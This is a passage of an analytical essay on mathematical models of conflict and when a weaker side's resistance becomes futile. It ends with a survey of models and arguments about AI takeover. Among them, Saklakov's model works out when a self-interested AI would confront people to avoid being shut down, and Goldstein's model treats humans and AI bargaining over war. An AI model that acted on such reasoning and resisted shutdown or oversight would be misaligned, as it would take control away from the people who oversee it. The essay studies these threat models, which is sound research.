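A long series of encounters works against a side that must win every one, and that can be the stronger side. An attacker who wins 90% of encounters will usually fail if the defender has 32 separate chances to stop the attack. Defenders can face the same problem, as in the conflicts over terrorism that Kovenock and Roberson describe, where the defender must protect every target and the attacker needs to succeed at only one. A defender with a 98% chance of holding each of 32 targets still has a 48% chance of losing at least one.

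### What makes the curve less steep

All these calculations depend on rules that real opponents may be able to change. In gambler's ruin, the weaker player does best with a few rounds at high stakes. If each player starts with ten coins and the weaker one has a 45% chance of winning each round, it wins 12% of matches when both stake one coin at a time, but 45% when both stake everything on a single round.

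The weaker side also does better if it can stop early. Playing for one coin at a time, the same player gets at least one coin ahead at some point in 80% of matches. If it could stop then and keep its gain, it would lose only in the other 20%, though it would lose all ten coins each time. In attrition, Kearney and Martin show that the weaker side draws level about twice as often as it wins. A force of 100 facing 110 has about a 12% chance of winning, but about a 23% chance of reaching a point where the two sides are equal and might agree to stop.

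A refuge can prevent the stronger side from finishing the fight. Suppose the weaker player can keep playing after losing its last coin, while the stronger player cannot. If play never stops, the weaker player is certain to win eventually, because a long enough run of luck will come. With ten coins each, this takes about 2,500 rounds on average. With 50 coins each, it takes about 29 billion, so the weaker player survives but can't expect to win in any useful length of time.

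Hiding has a similar effect in combat. In the defence analyst Seymour Deitchman's ambush model, hidden fighters aim at soldiers they can see, while the soldiers fire blindly into an area. Suppose both sides shoot equally fast, and a blind shot is a thousandth as likely to hit any given ambusher as an aimed shot is to hit a soldier. Five ambushers are then an even match for 100 soldiers, but it takes 20 to match 200 soldiers, because the ambushers have more targets to hit and face more blind fire. The ratio of soldiers to ambushers in an even fight falls from 20 to 1 in the smaller battle to 10 to 1 in the larger, so there is no fixed critical ratio.

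Splitting the stronger force can also reverse the result. Under the square law, 75 fighters lose to 100 of equal skill. But if the 75 can fight the 100 as two groups of 50, one after the other, they have about 56 survivors after beating the first group and 25 after beating the second.

Lanchester's basic equations describe isolated forces without reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes. In the earlier battle of 100 against 50, the smaller side wins if it gains 60 new fighters in each period that an average fighter takes to kill one opponent, even though it initially loses fighters faster than it replaces them. But about 150 reinforcements have to arrive before the battle ends, whereas just over 50 would have been enough if they had been there from the beginning.

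Luck evens out over many rounds only if the rounds are independent. If one cause affects them all, repetition doesn't make the result much more certain. In the match with 50 coins each, suppose there is a one in ten chance that the weaker player has secretly worked out its opponent's methods and so has the 55% chance of winning each round. Its chance of winning the match is then about 10%, not 0.004%. Similarly, an attack that needs 32 steps to work, each with a 90% chance, succeeds 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 90% of the time if they all depend on one tool that either works at every step or fails at the first.

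Second attempts also help an attacker who must complete a long chain of steps. If the attacker can try each step twice, and the attempts are independent, the chance of success at each step rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing the chain rises from 3% to 72%. A defender can prevent this by ensuring that the first failure reveals the attacker.

In the standard Blotto game, unused forces are worthless, so the stronger side has no reason to hold any back. Roberson and Kvasov examine a version in which both sides keep the forces they do not use. Suppose the weaker side has one unit, the stronger side has ten, and each of ten fields is worth ten units. The stronger side could win every field for certain by committing all ten units, but in the solution it uses an average of 9.5, so the weaker side wins about one field in 200.

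### The same ratio at different levels of investment

Political scientists call the ease of attacking compared with defending the offense-defense balance. One common definition is how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to win. If it takes $3 million to overcome a defense that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this definition assumes $6 million would be just enough to overcome a $2 million defense. They ask how an attack's outcome changes when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion.

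In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, and only so many troops can usefully fight at each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. In the example, there are ten points, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through.

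The model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers and users. The software has ten flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. The two sides search independently, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The table shows the average results when both sides invest equally. One unit of troops is the most that can fight at a single point.

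| Investment by each side | Troops that break through | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ratio is 1 to 1 in every row, but as both sides invest more, the attack goes from modest success to greater success and then to complete failure. At low levels of investment, the defender leaves gaps, and extra forces help the attacker exploit them. At high levels, the defender covers every point or finds every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France's defeat in 1940 may be an example. France's Maginot Line fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan took advantage of this. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have done notably better.

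The pattern holds only if the defender can, with enough investment, cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship can do this against missiles, because its interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its target half the time and every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and 100 against 100 produce 50. The defender's position therefore gets worse as both forces grow, even though their ratio stays the same. Defence against swarms of drones could follow either pattern, since defending drones can coordinate, hover and intercept several attackers in turn.

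Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate these simple models with historical cases but do not fit them to data. They find that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions, such as letting reinforcements arrive or giving extra effort diminishing returns. The defender does better if both sides tend to discover the same flaws. Automated tools might make such overlap more common, because they could search in more similar ways than people do.

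The cyberattack model also shows that a capability ratio can stop mattering when the number of flaws is limited. Suppose there are ten flaws and the attacker finds them four times as fast as the defender. When the defender has found one, the attacker has about 3.6 to use. When the defender has found five, the attacker has found all ten and can use the other five. Once the defender has found all ten, the attacker has none to use, even if it is 4,000 times as fast. This protection lasts only if nobody introduces new flaws, so the defender of real software would have to find flaws faster than developers add them.

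## When the weaker side does better by not fighting

The weaker side in a conflict also decides how much to commit, and it may commit nothing. Resistance is futile in the economic sense if it uses resources worth more than its expected gain, even when it has a considerable chance of success. In the models that follow, both sides make this calculation at the same time. The outcome is an equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own commitment.

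### Submission in the difference form

Hirshleifer gives an example using the difference form, in which the chance of winning depends on how many more units one side commits than the other. The prize is worth 400 units to the first side and 100 to the second, and the constant k, which sets how much a lead matters, is 0.04. In equilibrium, the first side commits 65.8 units. The second commits nothing and still has a 6.7% chance of winning.

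An extra unit of forces raises a side's chance of winning by at most one percentage point, and only when the sides are level. The second side values a percentage point at one unit, so it never gains more by committing forces than it gives up. The first side values a percentage point at four units, so it keeps adding forces until another unit would raise its chance by less than a quarter of a point, which happens at 65.8 units.

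The second side could have had an even chance of winning by also committing 65.8 units. But its expected winnings would have been 50, for a net loss of 15.8, whereas submitting leaves it with 6.7.

The two sides in this example differ in what they stand to win. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) shows that a difference in ability has the same effect. The numbers therefore also apply when both sides value the prize at 100 but one is four times as capable as the other. The more capable side then needs only about 16.5 units to match the effect of 65.8.

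In Hirshleifer's example, the second side would stay out even against an equal, so the example does not show a threshold at four to one. Under Ewerhart's conditions, a side that values the prize at 4/k or less never gains by fighting, whoever its opponent is, and here 4/k is exactly 100. Two such equals would both commit nothing and share the prize, which Hirshleifer calls peace.

When the prize is worth more than 4/k, the opponent's capability does matter. The table applies Ewerhart's conditions to two sides that value the prize equally, with k still at 0.04.

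| Value of the prize to each side | Capability ratio at which the weaker side always submits |
|---|---|
| 100 or less | any |
| 110 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 19 |

Against an opponent 18 times as capable, the weaker side never fights for a prize of 100 but fights at least sometimes for a prize of 200. Each of the last three rows has a critical ratio, but that ratio depends so heavily on the stakes that measuring it in one conflict would do little to predict it in another.

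The weaker side doesn't stop fighting all at once. In a range below the critical ratio, which Ewerhart calls insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force in place, and the weaker side usually stays inactive but occasionally launches a large surprise attack. With a prize of 150, the stronger side's force is equivalent to 79 of the weaker side's units, and each attack uses 112 units.

| Capability ratio | Chance that the weaker side attacks | Weaker side's overall chance of winning |
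|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 14% |
| 3.5 | 7% | 9% |
| 4 | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% |

As the ratio rises, attacks become rarer but no smaller. An observer would see long periods of quiet broken by serious violence, and could easily mistake the quiet for submission. The last column includes the few percent that the difference form gives even to a side that commits nothing.

Ewerhart uses historical cases to illustrate these changes, not to test them. The Spanish and Portuguese conquest of the Americas might show peace turning into submission after one side's ability increased. The North American fur trade made firearms affordable for Native Americans from the early 17th century, which could have turned submission into insurgency and then war.

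### Dropping out of a ratio contest

Submission of this kind cannot be an equilibrium in the ratio form. If the weaker side commits nothing, the stronger side wins everything with a single soldier and has no reason to send more. But then the weaker side can win half the time by sending one soldier too. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, give a short proof that in equilibrium, neither side is certain to commit nothing.

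The weaker side can still stay out some of the time. Let v1 be the value of the prize to the stronger side and v2 its smaller value to the weaker side, with both equally capable. Each side adds forces until the next unit would cost more than it is expected to bring in. If both sides are sure to fight, this makes their forces proportional to the values they put on the prize, so the weaker side's chance of winning is

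p = 1 / (1 + (v1/v2)^m)

where m is the decisiveness of the contest. The weaker side's expected winnings are p × v2, and its spending works out at m × (1 − p) times that amount. Fighting therefore loses money if m × (1 − p) is more than 1. Rearranged, this means that both sides are sure to fight only if

m ≤ 1 + (v2/v1)^m

*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) gives the same condition. The right-hand side is always greater than 1, so there is no critical ratio when m is 1 or less. The table covers values of m above 1.

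| Decisiveness (m) | Critical ratio (v1/v2) | Weaker side's chance of winning at that ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | – |
| 1.05 | 17 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 8.1 | 9% |
| 1.25 | 3.0 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |

Small changes in m change the critical ratio a lot, and estimates of m for real conflicts are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish 1.05 from 1.25. The last column shows that the weaker side can still have a substantial chance of winning at the critical ratio. When m is 1.5, a side with a one in three chance of winning is about to give up, because it spends as much on the contest as it can expect to win.

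Häfner and Nöldeke find the same condition when both sides value the prize equally but differ in effectiveness, so the ratios in the table can also be read as capability ratios. If the sides differ in both respects, the two ratios multiply. A defender that has a third of the invader's capability but values its territory three times as much as the invader does is therefore an equal opponent.

Above the critical ratio, the weaker side fights only some of the time. According to Sahm, *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests* (Wang 2010) works out this equilibrium for values of m up to 2. The stronger side commits a fixed force, and the weaker side chooses at random between committing nothing and committing one particular force. The stronger side's force must leave the weaker side no better off fighting than staying out, so the weaker side fights with a probability equal to the critical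 ratio divided by the actual ratio. When m is 1.5, it fights 79% of the time at 2 to 1, 40% at 4 to 1 and 16% at 10 to 1.

The weaker side's overall chance of winning is 33% at the critical ratio, 26% at 2 to 1, 13% at 4 to 1 and 5% at 10 to 1. Its behaviour changes at the critical ratio, but its chance of winning only starts to fall at a different rate there, with no sudden drop. *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests* (Ewerhart, 2017) proves that the equilibrium is unique for m up to 2, so there is no other equilibrium in that range with a sharper drop.

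All these results assume that resources saved by not fighting are worth keeping. If submission means death or the loss of everything, the saved resources are worth nothing to the weaker side, so it loses nothing by fighting. Resistance then cannot be futile in the economic sense, even if it is hopeless.

### When the larger commitment always wins

As m grows without limit, the ratio form becomes an all-pay auction, in which the side that commits more always wins and neither side gets its commitment back. If forces were fixed, the smaller one would never win, but here each side chooses its force without seeing the other's choice.

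Again, let the prize be worth v1 to the stronger side and v2 to the weaker. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) describes the only equilibrium. The stronger side commits a random amount between 0 and v2, with every amount equally likely. The weaker side commits nothing with probability 1 − v2/v1, and otherwise commits a random amount from the same range. When it fights, it wins half the time, so its overall chance of winning is v2/(2 × v1).

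| Ratio (v1/v2) | Chance that the weaker side stays out | Weaker side's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.5% |

So even when the side that commits more always wins, the weaker side's chance of winning can decline gradually as the gap in capability widens. To be certain of winning, the stronger side would have to commit v2 every time, which is more than it needs against an opponent that usually doesn't fight. It therefore commits less, and the weaker side sometimes wins. Sahm notes that the equilibria of all contests with m above 2 give the same results as the all-pay auction, so the same chances hold in those contests.

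As luck becomes less important, the difference form gives nearly the same result as the all-pay auction, according to *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025). With two sides, the chance that the weaker one stays out approaches 1 − v2/v1, its value in the all-pay auction. With more than two, any side that values the prize less than the second-highest value drops out completely once luck matters little enough.

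The weaker side has a chance of winning only when spending is secret. If the stronger side could commit v2 openly and irrevocably before the weaker side chose, the weaker side could win only by spending more than the prize was worth to it, so it would always stay out. The stronger side's expected profit would be v1 − v2, the same as when spending is secret.

A head start for the stronger side can also make the weaker side submit completely. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* analyses auctions in which one side begins with an advantage it doesn't have to bid for, such as a garrison already in place. If both sides value the prize at 100 and the stronger side is twice as capable, the weaker side wins 25% of the time without a head start. Its chance falls to 19% when the stronger side has a head start of 25 of its own units, and to 9% when the head start is 40. At 50, the weaker side would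 have to spend the full value of the prize just to match the head start, so it never fights and never wins. A head start of 50 is therefore a critical point in the strict sense, but the weaker side's chance declines to zero without a jump.

### The paradox of power

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that smaller or poorer parties often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict. The rich side gains relative to the poor one only if the conflict is decisive enough. Hirshleifer uses the poorer side's relative gains to explain why politics can redistribute income from rich to poor.

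Suppose both sides can either produce or fight, and they fight over everything they produce. Let one side have 150 units and the other 50, with each unit not used for fighting producing one unit of output, and let m be 1. The poor side has little output of its own to lose and a lot to win from the rich side, so in equilibrium it puts all 50 units into fighting. The rich side also uses 50, because moving many more into fighting would shrink the output it is fighting for. The remaining 100 units of output are split equally, although the rich side started with three times as much as the poor side.

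At 10 to 1, say 1,000 units against 100, the poor side again puts all its resources into fighting, and the rich side puts in about 232 units. The poor side gets 30% of the output with 9% of the resources. If m is 4, the contest is more decisive and the poor side gets only about 6%, even though the rich side commits less, about 198 units.

These examples concern differences in resources, but differences in capability work similarly. Suppose both sides have 100 units, m is still 1, and one side is ten times as effective at fighting. The less capable side puts 76 units into the conflict and the more capable side puts in 24. The less capable side then gets 24% of the output, compared with 9% if both sides fought equally hard. Being less capable makes it fight harder here, which is the opposite of what happens in the auction.

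One cause of the difference is what a side gives up by using effort. In the auction, it gives up the same amount for each unit, however many it has already used. In the production example, a side that uses a unit for fighting loses only its share of the output that unit would have produced. The poor side's share is small, so it loses little by fighting. Another cause is the level of decisiveness, since the ratio form has no dropout threshold when m is 1.

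In conflicts with more than two parties, effort also depends on how the prizes are divided. *Player strength and effort in contests* finds that stronger players put in more effort than weaker ones when the winner takes everything, but less when only the last-placed player gets nothing. A party that just needs to avoid coming last may therefore have good reason to resist hard even if it has almost no chance of coming first.

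### What a likely loser can get by bargaining

A party can also threaten to fight but then settle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, argues that war destroys things of value, so both sides could do better by agreeing in advance on a division close to the one they would expect war to produce.

Suppose the territory in dispute is worth 100, the weaker side has a 10% chance of winning all of it, and war would cost each side 5. War is then worth 5 to the weaker side (10 minus 5) and 85 to the stronger (90 minus 5). Any settlement that gives the weaker side between 5 and 15 is better for both than war. This is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. The weaker side might get more than 10, its expected share of the territory if it fought, because the stronger side also wants to avoid the cost of fighting.

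The weaker side's terms worsen gradually as its chance of winning falls to 5%. Below 5%, it would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win, so its threat to fight is no longer credible, and a stronger side that knows this can offer nothing. If the chance of winning follows the ratio form with equal resources, the critical capability ratio is 19 when m is 1 and about 4.4 when m is 2. But the least the weaker side would accept is already close to zero just before that ratio, so it loses little when the ratio crosses the threshold.

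The stronger side's costs do not affect this threshold, but they set the most it would concede. With a 1% chance of winning, the weaker side cannot credibly threaten war, yet the stronger side would still concede up to 6 to avoid one. The weaker side might obtain some of this if it could commit itself to fighting at a loss, for example by giving control to commanders who would resist regardless of losses.

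If a settlement is always possible, wars need an explanation. Fearon's explanations include private information and the difficulty of making binding promises. In the same dispute, suppose the weaker side knows its chance of winning is 20%, while the stronger side believes it is 10% and offers 12. War is worth 15 to the weaker side, so it refuses, although both would do better with a settlement at 20. Announcing its true strength wouldn't help, because a side with only a 10% chance would say the same.

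When the capability ratio is growing, the weaker side can't rely on the stronger side's promises. Suppose the weaker side has a 30% chance of winning today but will have only 5% in a year. Fighting now is worth 25 to it. From next year on, the stronger side will never concede more than 10, and nothing can make it keep an earlier promise to concede more. If most of the prize's value lies in the future, the weaker side does better to fight at once. A rapidly widening gap can therefore lead the weaker side to resist when it would have settled if the gap had been stable.

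The range also depends on who bears the costs. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of war without bearing its costs, which Ewerhart notes as an objection to Fearon's argument. If the stronger side's leader bears none of the cost of 5 in the first example, he will concede at most 10 instead of 15. If neither leader bears any cost, the range shrinks to a single acceptable division. Later writers have applied the same reasoning to bargaining between people and AI systems.

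### Retreat in animal contests

Animals settle many disputes over mates, food and territory without serious injury because one side retreats. This has let biologists study how the opponents' relative size or number relates to whether they fight.

The leading model is the sequential assessment game, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar introduced in *Evolution of Fighting Behaviour* (1983). Two animals do not know at first which is the better fighter. Each exchange of displays, pushes or bites gives both a noisy sample of their relative strength, but it also uses energy and risks injury. Each animal averages its samples and gives up when the average falls below a limit, which changes as the fight goes on and the estimate improves.

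An animal needs few exchanges to detect a large difference between itself and its opponent. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting a difference one tenth as large with the same confidence takes about a hundred times as many exchanges. The model therefore predicts short fights between badly matched opponents and long, dangerous ones between equals. Each animal follows a strict rule, but the samples contain errors, so the weaker animal's chance of winning falls gradually as the difference grows. An animal that values the prize more should also persist longer, as in the economic models.

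The biologist Susan Riechert found that in territorial disputes between funnel-web spiders (*Agelenopsis aperta*), the heavier spider usually won if it outweighed its rival by 10% or more. Owning the web mattered more when the two were closely matched. A ratio of 1.1 to 1 is small, but the cut-off only sorts contests into groups, so it does not show whether the chance of retreat jumps at 10%. Leimar, Steven Austad and Enquist (1991) tested the model itself by staging contests between male bowl and doily spiders, which fight over females, and varying the males' relative size and the value of winning. Males gave up sooner against much larger rivals, as the model predicts.

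Short fights between unequal opponents don't by themselves show that the loser compared its strength with its opponent's. Phillip Taylor and Robert Elwood pointed out in *The Mismeasure of Animal Contests* (2003) that the same pattern would arise if animals ignored their opponents and fought until they were exhausted. Small animals tire first, and the smaller of two badly matched opponents tends to be very small, so those fights would end early. The loser would then be retreating because of its own limits, not because of the ratio between the opponents. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to measure the effects of the winner's size and the loser's size separately.

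Chimpanzees offer a closer parallel to war, because they attack neighbouring communities in groups. *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies than Human Impacts* (Wilson et al., 2014) compiles five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities. Researchers observed 58 of the 152 killings in these records and inferred or suspected the rest. About two thirds were attacks on members of other communities. The attackers outnumbered the other side by a median ratio of eight to one.

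The eight-to-one ratio describes killings that took place, not the point at which chimpanzees become willing to attack, and a lone victim caught by a large party is much easier to kill than a member of a group. Wilson, Marc Hauser and Richard Wrangham (2001) tested willingness more directly in Uganda's Kibale National Park by playing the call of a single strange male to chimpanzee parties of different sizes. Parties with three or more adult males consistently called back and approached the loudspeaker together. Smaller parties usually stayed silent and approached less often.

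Approach therefore seems to have become gradually more likely as the ratio rose, and reliable at three to one. In *Chimpanzees and the Mathematics of Battle*, Wilson, Nicholas Britton and Nigel Franks (2002) fitted a model based on Lanchester's square law to these responses. The model predicts that when both sides have several males, a party should join a fight only if it outnumbers the other by at least 1.5 to 1. Under the square law, six fighters would beat four with about four and a half left. At lower ratios, a side may decline a fight it expects to win because it would lose too many fighters.

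## Where models and arguments about AI place the threshold

None of five formal models of conflict involving advanced AI derives a ratio at which resistance becomes hopeless. Two include an abrupt threshold in their definitions, a third assumes that the AI wins any fight it starts, and a fourth takes the chance of winning as an input. Only the fifth has a formula for that chance, and it describes a race between countries. Less formal arguments are more specific about where the threshold might lie, but each depends on a premise that its critics dispute.

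### Models that assume a step

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) examines the "paperclip apocalypse", Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all the world's resources into paperclips because its only goal is to make them. It uses a "jungle economy", where every agent has a strength and can take everything from anyone weaker. People's strengths range from 0 to 1. If the AI's strength is above 1 and it can always use more resources, it ends up with all of them.

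In Gans's model, the threshold is a ratio of 1 to 1, which follows from how the jungle is defined. An AI that is 1% stronger than the strongest person takes as much as one that is a thousand times stronger. Gans also assumes that the strong lose nothing by using their power and that the weak cannot form coalitions, so the AI has to outmatch only the strongest person. If 100 equally strong people could pool their strength, together they would be 50 times as strong as an AI with twice the strength of each person.

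In a second version, the AI starts with no strength and has to buy it with resources. Gans shows that the AI takes everything if each addition to its strength brings in more than it costs. Suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly across the range of strengths, and the cost of strength grows with its square. If matching the strongest person costs 40 units, the AI takes all 100 and has 60 left after the cost. If it costs 100 units, the AI does best by stopping halfway up the range, where it has spent 25 units to take 50, and the stronger half of humanity keeps its resources. If it costs 200, the AI stops a quarter of the way up. The AI's share therefore falls gradually as the cost of strength rises, even though each encounter is all-or-nothing.

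Gans mainly concludes that an AI built to make paperclips might not seek power at all. If it can improve only by switching on separate specialist AIs, a specialist in gaining power would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources too. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on. Gans acknowledges that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a slightly stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. If the paperclip AI expected to lose only part of its resources, it might accept the risk.

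Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident. A catastrophe requires six conditions:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
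- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Each condition in the tree is either true or false. If containment fails, the AI has a decisive strategic advantage; the tree does not include a partial advantage. Barrett and Baum also assume that nobody could make the AI's goals safe after its rise, because a superintelligence would presumably be "impervious to human interventions".

The probability of a yes-or-no event can change smoothly. Barrett and Baum don't assign probabilities to their conditions, but if the conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of catastrophe would be 1.6%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be 53%. The chance that containment fails could rise gradually with the AI's capability relative to that of the people containing it. Barrett and Baum allow for something like this when they suggest that enhanced humans might keep up with a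 slowly improving AI.

### When an AI would start a fight

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when a self-interested AI would try to seize control. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period that it keeps running. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p in each period. If it confronts them, it pays a one-off cost C and is then safe forever. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience, since a reward one period later is worth only γ times as much to it. The two choices are worth

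cooperating: 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

confronting: γ / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and p at 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AI, and confronting people is worth 99 minus the cost of confrontation. The AI therefore confronts people if that cost is below about 49 units. With γ at 0.9 and p at 10%, it does so only if the cost is below about 3.7 units.

These formulas don't include the AI's capability because Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. The thresholds concern the AI's patience and costs in a world where people can no longer resist.

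The model has implications for capability if success is uncertain. Suppose the AI loses all its future rewards if an attempt fails. The table shows how likely success must be before an attempt is worthwhile, with γ at 0.99 and C at 1. The last column converts this probability into the AI's power relative to people's, using the ratio form with decisiveness m equal to 1.

| Chance of shutdown per period | Chance of success needed | AI's power relative to people's |
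|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 13 times |
| 1% | 52% | 1.07 times |
| 10% | 10% | about 1/9 |
| 50% | 3% | about 1/32 |

An AI that expects people to shut it down soon has little to lose, so it would fight even if it were much weaker than they are. People would win most of those fights. The capability ratio at which an AI starts to rebel can therefore be far below the one at which people can no longer stop it.

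In Saklakov's final model, people can also move first, choosing between trusting the AI and shutting it down. Peace is stable only if the AI would be worse off fighting. Saklakov represents an AI with safe goals by making it lose so much from confrontation that it never fights.

### Bargaining with an AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining range to people and AI systems. He defines power as the chance of victory, so the model takes that chance as given, whereas a threshold claim has to explain it. He restricts the model to a wide "middle" range of AI capability. Much weaker systems would pose little risk, and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain, just as people do not bargain with the ants whose hills they step on.

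In the model, people can gain less from bargaining toward the top of that range. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. An AI with a 99% chance of victory then expects 79% of the original total from war, so it would concede up to 21% to avoid one. If war destroys only a thousandth, it would concede at most 1.1%. Goldstein expects the losses from conflict to shrink as one side becomes overwhelmingly stronger, so people's best possible settlement would gradually shrink too.

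Most of the paper concerns why the two sides might fight within the middle range. They may disagree about who would win, since nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. If people put their own chance at 60%, the AI puts its chance at 70%, and war destroys a fifth of the total, people will demand at least 48% of the total and the AI at least 56%. These demands add up to 104%, so no settlement is possible.

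Some settlements would also change the balance of power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes slightly stronger in the next round of bargaining, and if it accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capability and measuring capability better. These measures could make war less likely even if no one knows the capability ratio at which resistance becomes futile.

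### A race between countries

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. If both make the same choice, the leading country wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. This is Hirshleifer's difference form, with 1/σ in place of k.

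| Lead (Δ) | Trailing country's chance, σ = 0.1 | Trailing country's chance, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 8% |

As σ approaches zero, the curve becomes a step, again at equality. With σ at 0.01, a lead of 0.1 leaves the trailing country 1 chance in 22,000. No larger lead is critical in the model. The lead also has no unit. It combines computing power, research progress and national income, but Roussel and colleagues give no formula for combining them.

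A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1. A country that is 0.2 behind can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% this way, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI. If the winner takes everything, the trailing country will pause too only if it considers losing control at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

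The model represents the contest between people and the AI only by that 15%, which stays the same however capable the AI is. The model therefore cannot show how people's chances change as the AI improves.

### The argument from superiority

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argues that one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the same conclusion about superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument doesn't require knowing how the AI would win, just as a spectator can be confident that Stockfish will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves.

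The argument depends on the AI being superior in the contest as a whole. But an AI in conflict with people might start with far fewer resources, much as Stockfish started without a queen in titotal's games. The word "superior" also doesn't specify the size of the gap. A chess player rated 100 points below an opponent is inferior but still has an expected score of 36%. The confidence that the AI would win comes from examples with enormous gaps, so it is justified only if the gap between people and the AI would be just as large.

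People might also lose control without a fight. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand over most decisions that matter. The systems can also manipulate their way into making others. People then no longer control the future, and it turns out badly by their standards. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom it quotes as a supporter, compares people's position to that of an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell from interviews which candidates are honest.

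The page's main counterargument is that owning far superior software has not generally disempowered people, even when the software makes many decisions for them. A calculator is better than its owner at arithmetic but has no goals. The argument that a far more capable AI would disempower people therefore holds only if the AI has goals of its own as well as superior judgment, and if people cannot check what it is doing. Whether they can check depends as much on the methods available as on the gap in ability.

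### The best human groups as the threshold

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more definite threshold. It defines a strategically superhuman agent as one that is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. This includes predicting and persuading people and groups, building coalitions, and carrying out plans that take years. An AI that couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube could still qualify, because it could pay or persuade someone else to solve it.

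According to the post, AI agents pose no existential risk until they at least match humans strategically, but probably do soon after. If anyone creates a strategically superhuman agent whose goals conflict with human interests, and nobody limits its capabilities, the author would consider humanity to have lost. People might survive for some time, but they would be "more like pawns than players".

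A reader objected that a small agent running on a laptop, with little money, would not defeat humanity however well it reasoned. The author replied that such an agent would not meet the threshold, since strategic ability includes having the resources to act. The threshold is therefore a 1 to 1 ratio of power between the AI and the strongest human group.

An AI that matches the strongest group is still much weaker than all the groups combined. Suppose ten equally powerful groups unite against an AI that matches one of them. In the ratio form, the AI's chance of winning is 9% if m is 1 and 1% if m is 2. Like Gans's model, the post puts the threshold at the strongest single opponent, which is right only if the opponents fail to combine. The reader similarly doubted that even the most capable groups are all that powerful, though he agreed that an AI with superior strategy and $10 billion could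 do considerable damage.

The threshold also moves if people use AI to improve their own strategy, because the best human groups get better and an AI has to improve just to keep its position. The author accepts this but expects AI systems to be able to copy most such improvements, with exceptions such as brain-computer interfaces. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that a rogue agent's chance of taking over depends mostly on how capable it is relative to other agents, so the danger lies in capability becoming concentrated. If many parties have comparable AI, even a very capable system may have no large lead over its opponents.

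### Whether one AI can outmatch a society

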